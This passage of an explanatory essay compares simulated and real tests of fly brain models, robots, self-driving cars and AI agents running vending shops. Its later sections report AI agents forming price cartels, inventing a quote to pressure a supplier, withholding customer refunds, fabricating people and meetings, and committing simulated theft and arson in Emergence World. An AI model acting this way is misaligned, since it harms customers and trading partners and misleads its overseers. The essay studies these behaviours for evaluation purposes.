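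They also point out that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation, and recommend testing its neural activity, its behaviour in a body and its responses to controlled disturbances. Such tests could still show only that a model behaves like a typical fly. Mapping a connectome requires slicing up the brain, so Shiu and colleagues had to test their predictions on other flies. Those predictions could succeed because fly brains are very alike. The 20 "flies" in Minnick and colleagues' arenas all had the same female's wiring, with different random inputs and starting conditions.

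To justify a claim about an individual fly, researchers would need to record its behaviour and neural activity in many situations while it was alive, and switch some of its neurons on and off. They would then map its brain, including the molecules that affect how its synapses work, and build a model without using some of the earlier results. The model should predict the withheld results better than a model of an average fly, and better than one built in the same way from another fly's brain.

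Suppose flies in general choose one of two odours 60 percent of the time, but one particular fly chooses it 80 percent of the time. A good model of that fly should predict about 80 percent, rather than the 60 percent expected of the species. If the living fly's rate varied between 75 and 85 percent from day to day, nobody could reasonably demand a prediction closer than that range. This standard is stricter than the one for an emulated games console, because even a second living fly would fail it. One matching preference could be luck, so the comparison would have to cover many behaviours and interventions.

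Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, and that wiring and activity data from the same individual are very rare. They recommend collecting such data first in worms, young zebrafish and flies. The worm is the easiest to start with because its nervous system is small, but even in worms, one neuron's response to another can vary in size, and sometimes in sign, between trials and between animals. A model would therefore need to predict how often each response occurs.

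A memory would make a particularly good test. Researchers could teach one fly to avoid an odour that most flies like, map its brain, and see whether a simulation built from the map, with no other information about the training, avoids the same odour. But if the training just weakened existing synapses, as it does in Minnick and colleagues' model, a map that only counts synapses could contain no trace of the memory.

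## Robots and cars tested in simulation

Engineers use simulators to train controllers for real robots because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. A controller is the program that decides how a robot moves. A controller that does well in the simulator often does worse on the real machine, and roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap.

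### Where the gap comes from

Contact between objects is hard to simulate because a small error can change the outcome. Suppose a robot's two-fingered gripper lifts a 350-gram can, which weighs about 3.4 newtons. If each finger presses with a force N, friction can support at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the can. If N is 4 newtons and the simulation sets μ to 0.5, the limit is 4 newtons and the can stays in the gripper. If the real μ is 0.4, the limit is 3.2 newtons and the can slips. The controller would then fail every time on the real robot, despite succeeding in every simulated trial.

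Simulated sensor data is often cleaner than real data. A simulated camera may leave out shadows and glare, and a simulated distance sensor may give the same reading every time, while a real one fluctuates. Delays matter most at high speed. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds. If the real camera and computer take that long and the simulation leaves out the delay, the controller will steer the real drone using a position that is a metre out of date.

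Training can make these errors worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on robot navigation in which controllers could exploit the simulator's flaws. For example, if a simulated robot slides along a wall without losing speed, it may learn to steer into walls. A trick that depends on such a flaw stops working outside the simulator, unlike Thompson's circuit, which exploited real effects that nobody had planned.

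### Noise and the Khepera robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether neural networks evolved in a careful simulation would behave the same way on a real robot. They simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with sensors for infrared and ambient light, using equations whose constants they had measured on the real robot. They then evolved networks in the simulation to avoid obstacles or move towards a light. The networks behaved much the same on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

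The amount of noise in a simulation matters. Without noise, a network can come to rely on differences between readings that are too small for a real sensor to distinguish reliably. Too much noise may also cause problems. For example, a network might learn to rely on a random jolt to free the robot from a corner, and that jolt might never happen on the real robot.

*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* traces the standard advice to 1993. The advice was to base the simulation on data from the real robot, add noise to the simulated sensors and movements, and calibrate the simulation with tests on the robot. Later methods mostly develop these ideas.

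### Measuring, randomising and correcting

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and set the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. Li and colleagues did this for robot arms. They took recordings of a real arm carrying out a known series of commands and sent the same commands to the simulated arm. They then measured how far apart the two grippers were at each moment. The average distance is

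error = (1/T) · Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the real gripper's position at moment i, x′ᵢ is the simulated one's, and T is the number of moments. They added a similar term for the angle of the gripper. A program then searched for the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints that made the total smallest, narrowing the range of the search over three rounds. With the settings from the real arm's own controller, the simulated arm had missed a can that the real arm picked up. After the search, it picked up the can too.

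System identification can only find the right values for quantities that the simulator already contains, so it would not have helped with Thompson's circuit.

Engineers can also vary the simulator during training, which they call domain randomisation. For the can, they might draw a new μ between 0.3 and 0.7 for every attempt. At 0.3, each finger must press with at least 5.7 newtons, so a controller trained on the whole range will learn to grip at least that hard. It will then also succeed on the real can, even if nobody has measured the friction. However, the controller may grip harder than necessary and crush something soft, or fail if the real value lies outside the range. Li and colleagues list walking and delicate handling with robotic fingers among the successes of this method. Thompson's proposal to test each circuit on several chips used the same idea.

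A further method is to keep the simulator and learn its mistakes. Engineers run the robot for a while, compare each real movement with the simulator's prediction, and train a model to predict the difference, or residual. The improved simulator then uses

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction,

where the correction depends on the current state and the command. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will lose 3 metres a second in a tight turn, but real drones lose 3.6. The model will learn to subtract another 0.6 in similar turns, even if nobody has worked out the airflow responsible.

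### A drone that beat champions

The drone Swift is the best-known success of learned corrections. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained its controller in a simulator that they corrected with data from the real drone. One correction was for the drone's motion, including air forces that the simulator left out, and another was for errors in its perception. During a race, a neural network found the gates in the onboard camera's video, and the drone combined these detections with motion-sensor data to estimate its position and speed.

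The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, on a track with seven square gates in an area 25 metres across. Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game* reported that Swift won 15 of 25 races against some of the world's best pilots. Its fastest lap was half a second faster than the best human lap, according to NEDO, a Japanese research agency.

NEDO also reports that the human pilots adapted better to change. Swift could not cope with conditions unlike those in its training, such as a brighter room. The roboticist Guido de Croon, whose comments appear in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, said that to win on any course, Swift would have to deal with wind, changing light and less clearly marked gates. A learned correction makes the simulator more accurate in the conditions where engineers collected the data, but there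 is no particular reason to expect it to be right about a windy day if all the flights took place in a hangar.

### Five controllers, two sets of scores

Engineers also use simulators to test controllers before trying them on real robots. Suppose five controllers have the following success rates:

| Controller | In simulation | In reality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
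| B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| D | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| E | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the simulator overstates success by 24.6 points on average. Someone who wanted a controller that works at least half the time would accept all five based on their simulated scores, but only A and B meet that standard in reality.

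The simulator also ranks C above D, although D does slightly better in reality. This mistake hardly matters, because the two differ by only 2 points. If each had 50 real trials, that would be 21 successes against 20, which could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, the mean maximum rank violation. A controller's violation is the largest real difference in success between it and any controller that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and the measure is the average violation over all the controllers. Here C and D each have a violation of 0.02 and the others have none, so the result is 0.04 / 5 = 0.008. If the simulator had swapped A and E instead, each of them would have had a violation of 0.30.

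A high correlation can also come from including some very bad controllers. Without A and E, the correlation in the example falls from 0.96 to 0.80, though the simulator hasn't changed. A developer choosing between two nearly finished versions needs to know how well the simulator distinguishes controllers of similar quality, and a correlation across controllers of widely varying quality doesn't show that.

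### A simulated laboratory

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that copy the setups laboratories use to test two kinds of robot arm. They ran the same controllers in simulation and on the real arms, in about 1,500 trials. The controllers were trained on data from human demonstrations with real robots, so they had no chance to learn the simulator's flaws. This makes the comparison simpler than it would be for a controller like Swift's.

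The researchers approximated the laboratory by putting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, copying the real objects' colours and textures onto them, and tuning the arm's movements as described above. They also tried averaging the scores over many versions of the scene with randomised appearances. For comparison, they used a method that needs no simulator, measuring how far each controller's actions differed from recorded human demonstrations. The averages below are for six controllers on three tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer.

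| Method of testing | Correlation with real success | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator matched to the laboratory's appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| Average over randomised appearances | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Difference from recorded demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |

Randomisation helps in training because the controller can learn to cope with the variety. In testing, it no longer learns, so an odd-looking scene may confuse it. One controller, Octo-Base, never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3 percent of trials after the researchers corrected them. It had failed because the arm looked unfamiliar, which is different from recognising that it was being tested, as some AI agents do.

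Making only part of the scene more realistic could make the rankings less accurate. On the drawer task, the rank violation was 0.087 when the researchers did not match appearances. It rose to 0.142 when they matched the background and the drawer but not the robot, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. Matching all three also halved the difference between simulated and real success rates, but 13.6 points remained. SIMPLER is therefore much better at ranking controllers than at predicting how often each will succeed. Li and colleagues say that ranking was their aim, and that simulation should not replace real tests.

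One of the six controllers came from the very beginning of its training and did badly everywhere, which probably raised the correlations. Changing one thing at a time, both in simulation and on the real robot, gave stronger evidence that the two agree. New plain colours on the table lowered success by an average of 4 percent on the real robot and 2 percent in simulation, and new patterns lowered it by 25 and 24 percent. Octo-Base had also appeared more sensitive than another controller to the look of the arm in simulation, and the researchers confirmed this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper.

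They also varied the can's mass, the friction of the gripper and the friction of the drawer. Success rates changed by up to 15 percent, but the ranking of controllers remained reliable. An error in friction can therefore matter much less for comparing controllers than for predicting their scores, since it may affect all the controllers similarly. All of these tests used rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate, so the results may not carry over to cloth or liquids.

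### Testing a robot inside generated video

Anyone building a simulated object has to supply its shape, weight, friction and appearance. A video model can remove most of this work by generating what the robot's cameras would see. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to do this by training it further on recordings of robots.

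A test starts with an image of the scene from four cameras and an instruction, such as putting some grapes in a box. The controller plans its next movements, and the video model generates the images that should follow. These images go back to the controller, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. The team tested eight versions of the Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments.

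The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. SIMPLER and the video model show why a developer can't subtract a standard allowance from every simulated score: one simulator may overestimate a robot's performance while another underestimates it.

The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, and set up the same scenes in reality. For the best controller, the correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86. The model correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and that handling an unfamiliar object would matter most. Videos can also show designers how a controller fails, which can be more useful than a success rate. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a more familiar banana.

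Like the learned weather models, the video model has no equations of motion. It also has no separate number for friction or weight, so a tester cannot add 100 grams to the can and leave everything else unchanged, which is possible in SIMPLER. It also makes different mistakes, such as a new object appearing from nowhere in one video while the gripper was handling another. The model still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and eight seconds is too short for many household tasks.

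The simulator was nevertheless accurate enough to reveal some dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real robots and props, with the same results. Finding faults this way doesn't require a very accurate simulator, because engineers can check each suspected fault on the real machine. Showing that a robot has no such faults is much harder, because the simulated video may not show every failure, and engineers won't know to check for the ones it misses.

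Choromanski and colleagues cite two other video-based simulators from 2025, Ctrl-World and WorldGym, which also gave some indication of how often controllers would succeed at familiar tasks in reality. But testers still need some real trials to get a trustworthy success rate. Suppose a controller succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. Testers set up 50 of those scenes in reality, and the controller succeeds in 24 of them (48 percent), compared with 36 (72 percent) in simulation. The simulated success rate for those 50 scenes was 24 percentage points too high, so a corrected estimate for the full set is 70 − 24 = 46 percent.

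The improvement over using the 50 real trials alone depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the result in individual scenes. If simulated and real results disagreed in 14 of the 50 scenes, the estimate would be uncertain by about ±13 percentage points, compared with ±14 for the real trials alone. If they disagreed in only 4 scenes, with 26 simulated and 24 real successes, the uncertainty would fall to about ±8 points. So a simulator that ranks controllers very well may still save hardly any real trials when it is used to estimate how often one controller works.

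### Which parts of a car to simulate

Driving software has to handle far more situations than anybody can stage on a test track. If a tester picks ten values for each of five features, such as the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it, there are 100,000 combinations. At ten minutes each, they would take almost two years of continuous testing. Simulation can run them all, but only some parts of the test need to be simulated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines several arrangements:

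| Arrangement | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving program, or something very close to it | The car's hardware and its surroundings |
| Hardware in the loop | One of the car's subsystems, running its final software | The parts and surroundings connected to it |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, on a track or test bed | Traffic and other surroundings |
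| Test track | The car and the road | Nothing, though dummies may stand in for people |

A test that puts a real car among simulated traffic does not need to simulate parts such as the brakes. If the car is on a track, the test does not need to simulate the grip of its tyres either.

The regulation also distinguishes closed-loop tests, in which the simulated traffic reacts to the car, from open-loop tests, which may just replay recorded traffic. If the driver in a recording kept going but the software under test brakes, the car behind carries on as recorded and hits the braking car, though a real driver might have slowed down. The replay has the same weakness as the recording of the two-bit machine.

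### What the EU requires of a simulator

The 2022 regulation lets manufacturers use simulated results to help show that a fully automated vehicle is safe, on condition that they show the simulator is credible. The manufacturer must

1. state what the simulator is for, and what its assumptions and limits are,
2. justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones for that purpose,
3. check the code, estimate the numerical errors and find out which settings affect the results most,
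4. compare simulated and real results in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions the car is designed for,
5. estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary, and
6. document all of this in a "simulation handbook".

The manufacturer must also show that the people who check and use the simulator have suitable training. The approval authority reviews the documents and can run its own physical tests.

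The comparison in step 4 can use quantities such as the rate at which the car detects objects, its speed over time, or the moment when it starts to brake. These give more information than whether the car passed. Two cars can both stop before hitting a pedestrian, even if one brakes a second later and stops in time only because the road is dry.

Safety margins also explain why a simulator that ranks cars correctly may not be accurate enough. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian. If simulated and real stopping points have differed by up to 0.8 metres on the track, the real car would still stop at least 0.7 metres short in similar conditions. If they have differed by up to 2 metres, the simulated stop doesn't show that the real car would miss the pedestrian, even if the simulator always ranks this car's brakes correctly against those of other cars.

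The regulation sets no general limit on the difference between simulated and real results. A fixed limit would be hard to choose, since an error of half a metre may be harmless on a motorway but serious in a car park. Without one, the manufacturer has a lot of influence over the standard its own simulator must meet, and how strict that standard is depends a lot on how critically the authority reads the manufacturer's justification.

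One especially demanding requirement is that the scenarios used to check the simulator must be good enough to ensure that it also behaves properly in other scenarios. Swift's trouble with a brighter room shows how hard it is to be sure of that. A manufacturer can make the claim more plausible by testing extreme conditions and explaining the physics, but no finite set of comparisons can prove it.

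In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules to let manufacturers get approval for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking. Other uses remained limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The amendment did not change the requirements for simulators.

### The UN rules of 2026

At a UN forum on 24 June 2026, countries established a global technical regulation for automated driving by consensus, with China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among those voting for it, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum also adopted a parallel regulation for approving vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, says Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027. That fits the forecast of late 2026 or early 2027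 in CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), though UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had said it would take about a month.

Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A late amendment, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator. rFpro, another company that sells simulation software, reports in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft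 also required manufacturers to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results.

Under a passage of Regulation 185 quoted by Foretellix, assessors judge whether the three kinds of test together cover enough of the situations the car will meet. A track test can therefore fill a gap in the simulations, and a simulation can fill a gap in the track tests. Counting simulated kilometres would be a poor substitute, because an assessor would learn very little about how the car behaves around a cyclist at a junction from a million kilometres on an empty motorway.

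An assessor's confirmatory tests may also take place in simulation. Under an explanatory proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests are expected to stay within the simulator's capabilities. This limit is sensible, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, both may miss the same fault. A few physical tests in conditions where the simulator's predictions are least certain would be a better check than many more simulated tests.

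UN working groups are discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests under other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, uncertainty and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

Both sets of rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must report every year and show that the cars' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale. Suppose the earlier tests implied one emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres, but the cars make three. The manufacturer would then have to find out whether the simulated traffic was too easy, the real sensors were worse than the simulated ones, or the cars were driving in places the tests had left out.

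## An AI agent running a simulated shop and a real one

A simulated shop mostly has to reproduce messages, orders and prices, which are much easier to imitate than the tyres, cameras and pedestrians in a driving simulator. Since 2025, AI agents have managed both simulated and real vending machines under similar instructions, so researchers can compare how they do nearly the same job in the two settings.

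### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well language models can run a simple vending machine business for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, keep the machine's 12 slots filled, set prices and collect the cash. It sends written instructions to a second program, which does the physical jobs, such as filling the slots.

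The agent can search the web. Its input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its own history, so it also has tools for keeping notes. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold goods at their wholesale price.

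When the agent emails a real wholesaler's address, the language model GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the company from the web. A formula calculates what customers buy, so they can't ask for a discount. For each product, GPT-4o picks a usual price, the daily sales at that price, and how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a drink usually costs $2 and sells 10 a day, and each 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. At $2.40, 20 percent more, the machine sells 7 a day. The program then adjusts this number for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds some random noise.

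Each model had five runs. One person also did the task for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the sales of every product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human never noticed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. Its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. The human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but they played only once, so this can't be checked.

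Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the arrival date in the supplier's email, although they might not arrive until later that day. It only needed to wait a few hours. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cyber crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and cut its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

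Backlund and Petersson also changed one setting at a time, which would be difficult in a real shop. Removing the daily fee did not raise GPT-4o mini's sales, and giving it a longer memory made its results worse. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, so a full memory can't fully explain why it stopped.

### Rivals, refunds and price cartels

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to the research group Epoch AI, it builds on lessons from real machines. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could bring in about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI says the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled human could.

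In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the later Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the old tactics returned with Claude Fable 5, which invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier. In some of the company's other simulations, that model formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

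Opus 5 paid its simulated customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. That may well have been true in the simulator, much as a simulated robot can slide along a wall without slowing down. But GPT-5.6 Sol won while paying out $655 in refunds, so withholding them was not necessary for success.

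### The office fridge

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to see how the simulated results would carry over to a physical shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month of trading in the company's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop, which was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service.

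Even this shop was partly simulated. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. They also restocked the fridge. The customers, goods and money were real.

The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Its steepest loss came from buying cubes for more than it charged for them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even though staff could get the same drink free from a fridge beside the shop.

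Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One customer pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It did refuse requests for harmful substances.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, a person who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. When employees objected that a program can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting at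 which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and resumed normal work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

### More tools and a manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also take payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and it came to rarely lose money in any week.

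Anthropic also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full value of a sale. Seymour Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them helped more.

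The drop in discounts is hard to attribute to the software alone, because employees had also grown tired of haggling and moved on to other tricks. One employee got both agents to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a vote had made their colleague Mihir the chief executive. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

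Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. This is the closest so far to a test in which only the customers changed, and it suggests that the office shop made a profit partly because its customers had stopped trying to ruin it.

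### A shop on Union Street

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a full-size shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders use the shop to find out what Luna cannot handle and to improve their simulated tests.

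Luna found contractors and hired two people, but SFist (2026) reported that it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. Later rota mistakes closed the shop for several days, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and eventually put them on sale. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, having forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

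Luna has resisted bargaining better than Claudius did. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that a visitor tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and failed. But the founders told Good Morning America that early on the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in only $2,000. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000. The rent alone is about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day for the simulated machine, so a manager could do far better than Claudius and still lose more money.

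Another agent ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which had no stove. When staff pointed this out, the agent suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded (Willison, 2026).

### What the simulation predicted

One kind of failure seen in the Vending-Bench simulation later occurred in the real shop. In both settings, the agent sometimes built a small misunderstanding into an elaborate story and acted on it, writing to the FBI in the simulation and to Anthropic's security team in the real shop. Agents also set low prices in both. In the simulation, GPT-4o mini sold more goods than the human but finished with a lower net worth.

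The original simulation could not have produced the discounts, the giveaways or the invented election, however many times it was run, because its customers never wrote to the agent. Bird and Layzell's accidental radio had a similar cause, since nobody had thought to include the outside influence that mattered. Vending-Bench 2 does include refund demands, but the real shops had already been running for months by then, so it corrected the earlier omission rather than predicting what happened in the shops.

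Some of the simulated failures did not recur in the real shop. All the models in the first simulation eventually stopped selling, on average, but neither of Anthropic's reports describes Claudius giving up on the business or forgetting how to use its tools. Newer models may explain this, but so may help from people nearby. A customer could tell Claudius that a delivery was late, and its overseers took control back from the false chief executive. Price cartels did not appear in the office either, but Claudius had no competing agents there.

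The agents in the office gave far too many refunds, while Opus 5 in the Arena gave almost none. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it behave like a friend instead of a trader. That fits the office, where colleagues were asking in person, but doesn't explain the Arena result. Since the models and instructions also differed, the contrast doesn't show that real customers make an agent generous.

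### A fairer comparison

Almost everything changed between the settings:

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff, then reporters | The public |
| Physical work | A second program | Andon Labs' staff | Staff of both companies | Two hired workers |
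| Runs | Five per model | One | One business, repeatedly altered | One |

The last row may matter most, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulated results ranged from no sales to well over $2,000 with the same weights and instructions each time. A single real shop could fall anywhere in a range like that, so the loss in the first phase might have been bad luck. Both the tools and the models were newer in the second phase, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone. People also did more of the managing than the publicity suggests. One clerk at Andon Market said "It's almost like I'm running the store" and described the AI as having a checklist.

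To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would keep the agent fixed, with the same model version, instructions, tools and rules about when people may step in. They would build the simulated shop as a copy of the real one, with the same products and wholesale prices, and then replace the real parts separately. Suppose the average monthly profits came out like this:

| | Pretend goods and money | Real goods and money |
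|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | $400 | $350 |
| Real customers | −$50 | −$100 |

Real customers lower the profit by $450 here and real goods by only $50, so the simulated customers are the part to improve.

Each of the four arrangements would need many runs. If the profits of identical shops have a standard deviation of $450, about 16 shops per arrangement would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a $450 difference in average profit between two arrangements. Detecting a $225 difference would take about 63 per arrangement. Sixteen real fridges would be expensive but not unreasonable for a company that already had seven. The researchers would have to assign offices at random, since staff in some offices haggle more than in others.

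A cheaper test would look at single decisions. The setting can affect the agent only through the history it receives, including any clue that it is in a test. Researchers could take the record of a real shop up to the moment when a customer asks for a free cube, and run the agent from that point a hundred times. They could then replace the customer's message with one written by a simulated customer and run the agent another hundred times. If the agent gives the cube away 60 times with the real message and 10 times with the simulated one, the simulated customer is not persuasive enough. If the numbers match, the simulator can reproduce this request, but researchers would still need to check whether it makes such requests as often as real people do. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer simulated vending business, makes the related point that final results alone explain little about why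 agents succeed or fail.

### A simulated town with no real counterpart

Emergence World, a simulation of towns of AI agents, cannot be compared with a matching real system, because no real town of AI agents exists. In 2026 the New York company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, for just over two weeks (Desmarais, 2026). The agents had to earn "energy" to survive, and could talk, vote, plan and form relationships. The rules forbade theft, assault and arson, but agents could still commit them.

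Ten agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 recorded "crimes" in 15 days, while agents running on Claude committed none, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Two of the Gemini agents, Mira and Flora, declared themselves romantic partners, lost patience with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. Malwarebytes reports that agents running on GPT-5-mini committed hardly any crimes, but all died within a week because they failed at the tasks they needed to survive.

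The crime totals need to be compared with care because the simulated worlds lasted for different lengths of time. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) gives 180 crimes for the agents running on Grok, whose world died out within four days. That is about 45 a day, the same rate as in the Gemini world, which lasted longer.

Emergence AI argues that ordinary tests are like exams, with separate tasks, tidy surroundings and a few hours to finish. Its worlds run for weeks and include live news and weather, so agents have time to form relationships and gradually develop behaviour that nobody programmed. This is a reasonable case for long tests, and Vending-Bench also found failures that appeared only after weeks of simulated trading.

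Without a real counterpart, such a test can still show that a behaviour is possible, such as a model stealing after being told not to. It can also show that other agents affect an agent's conduct. According to Sumsub (2026), agents that had behaved safely alongside others running the same model became more aggressive or deceptive in worlds that mixed several models. The test can't show how often the same model would steal from a real employer, where theft might be harder, less useful or more likely to have consequences. Even the ranking of models is uncertain, because there are no real-world results to check it against. SIMPLER's rankings of robot controllers earned some trust because researchers checked them against real robot arms.

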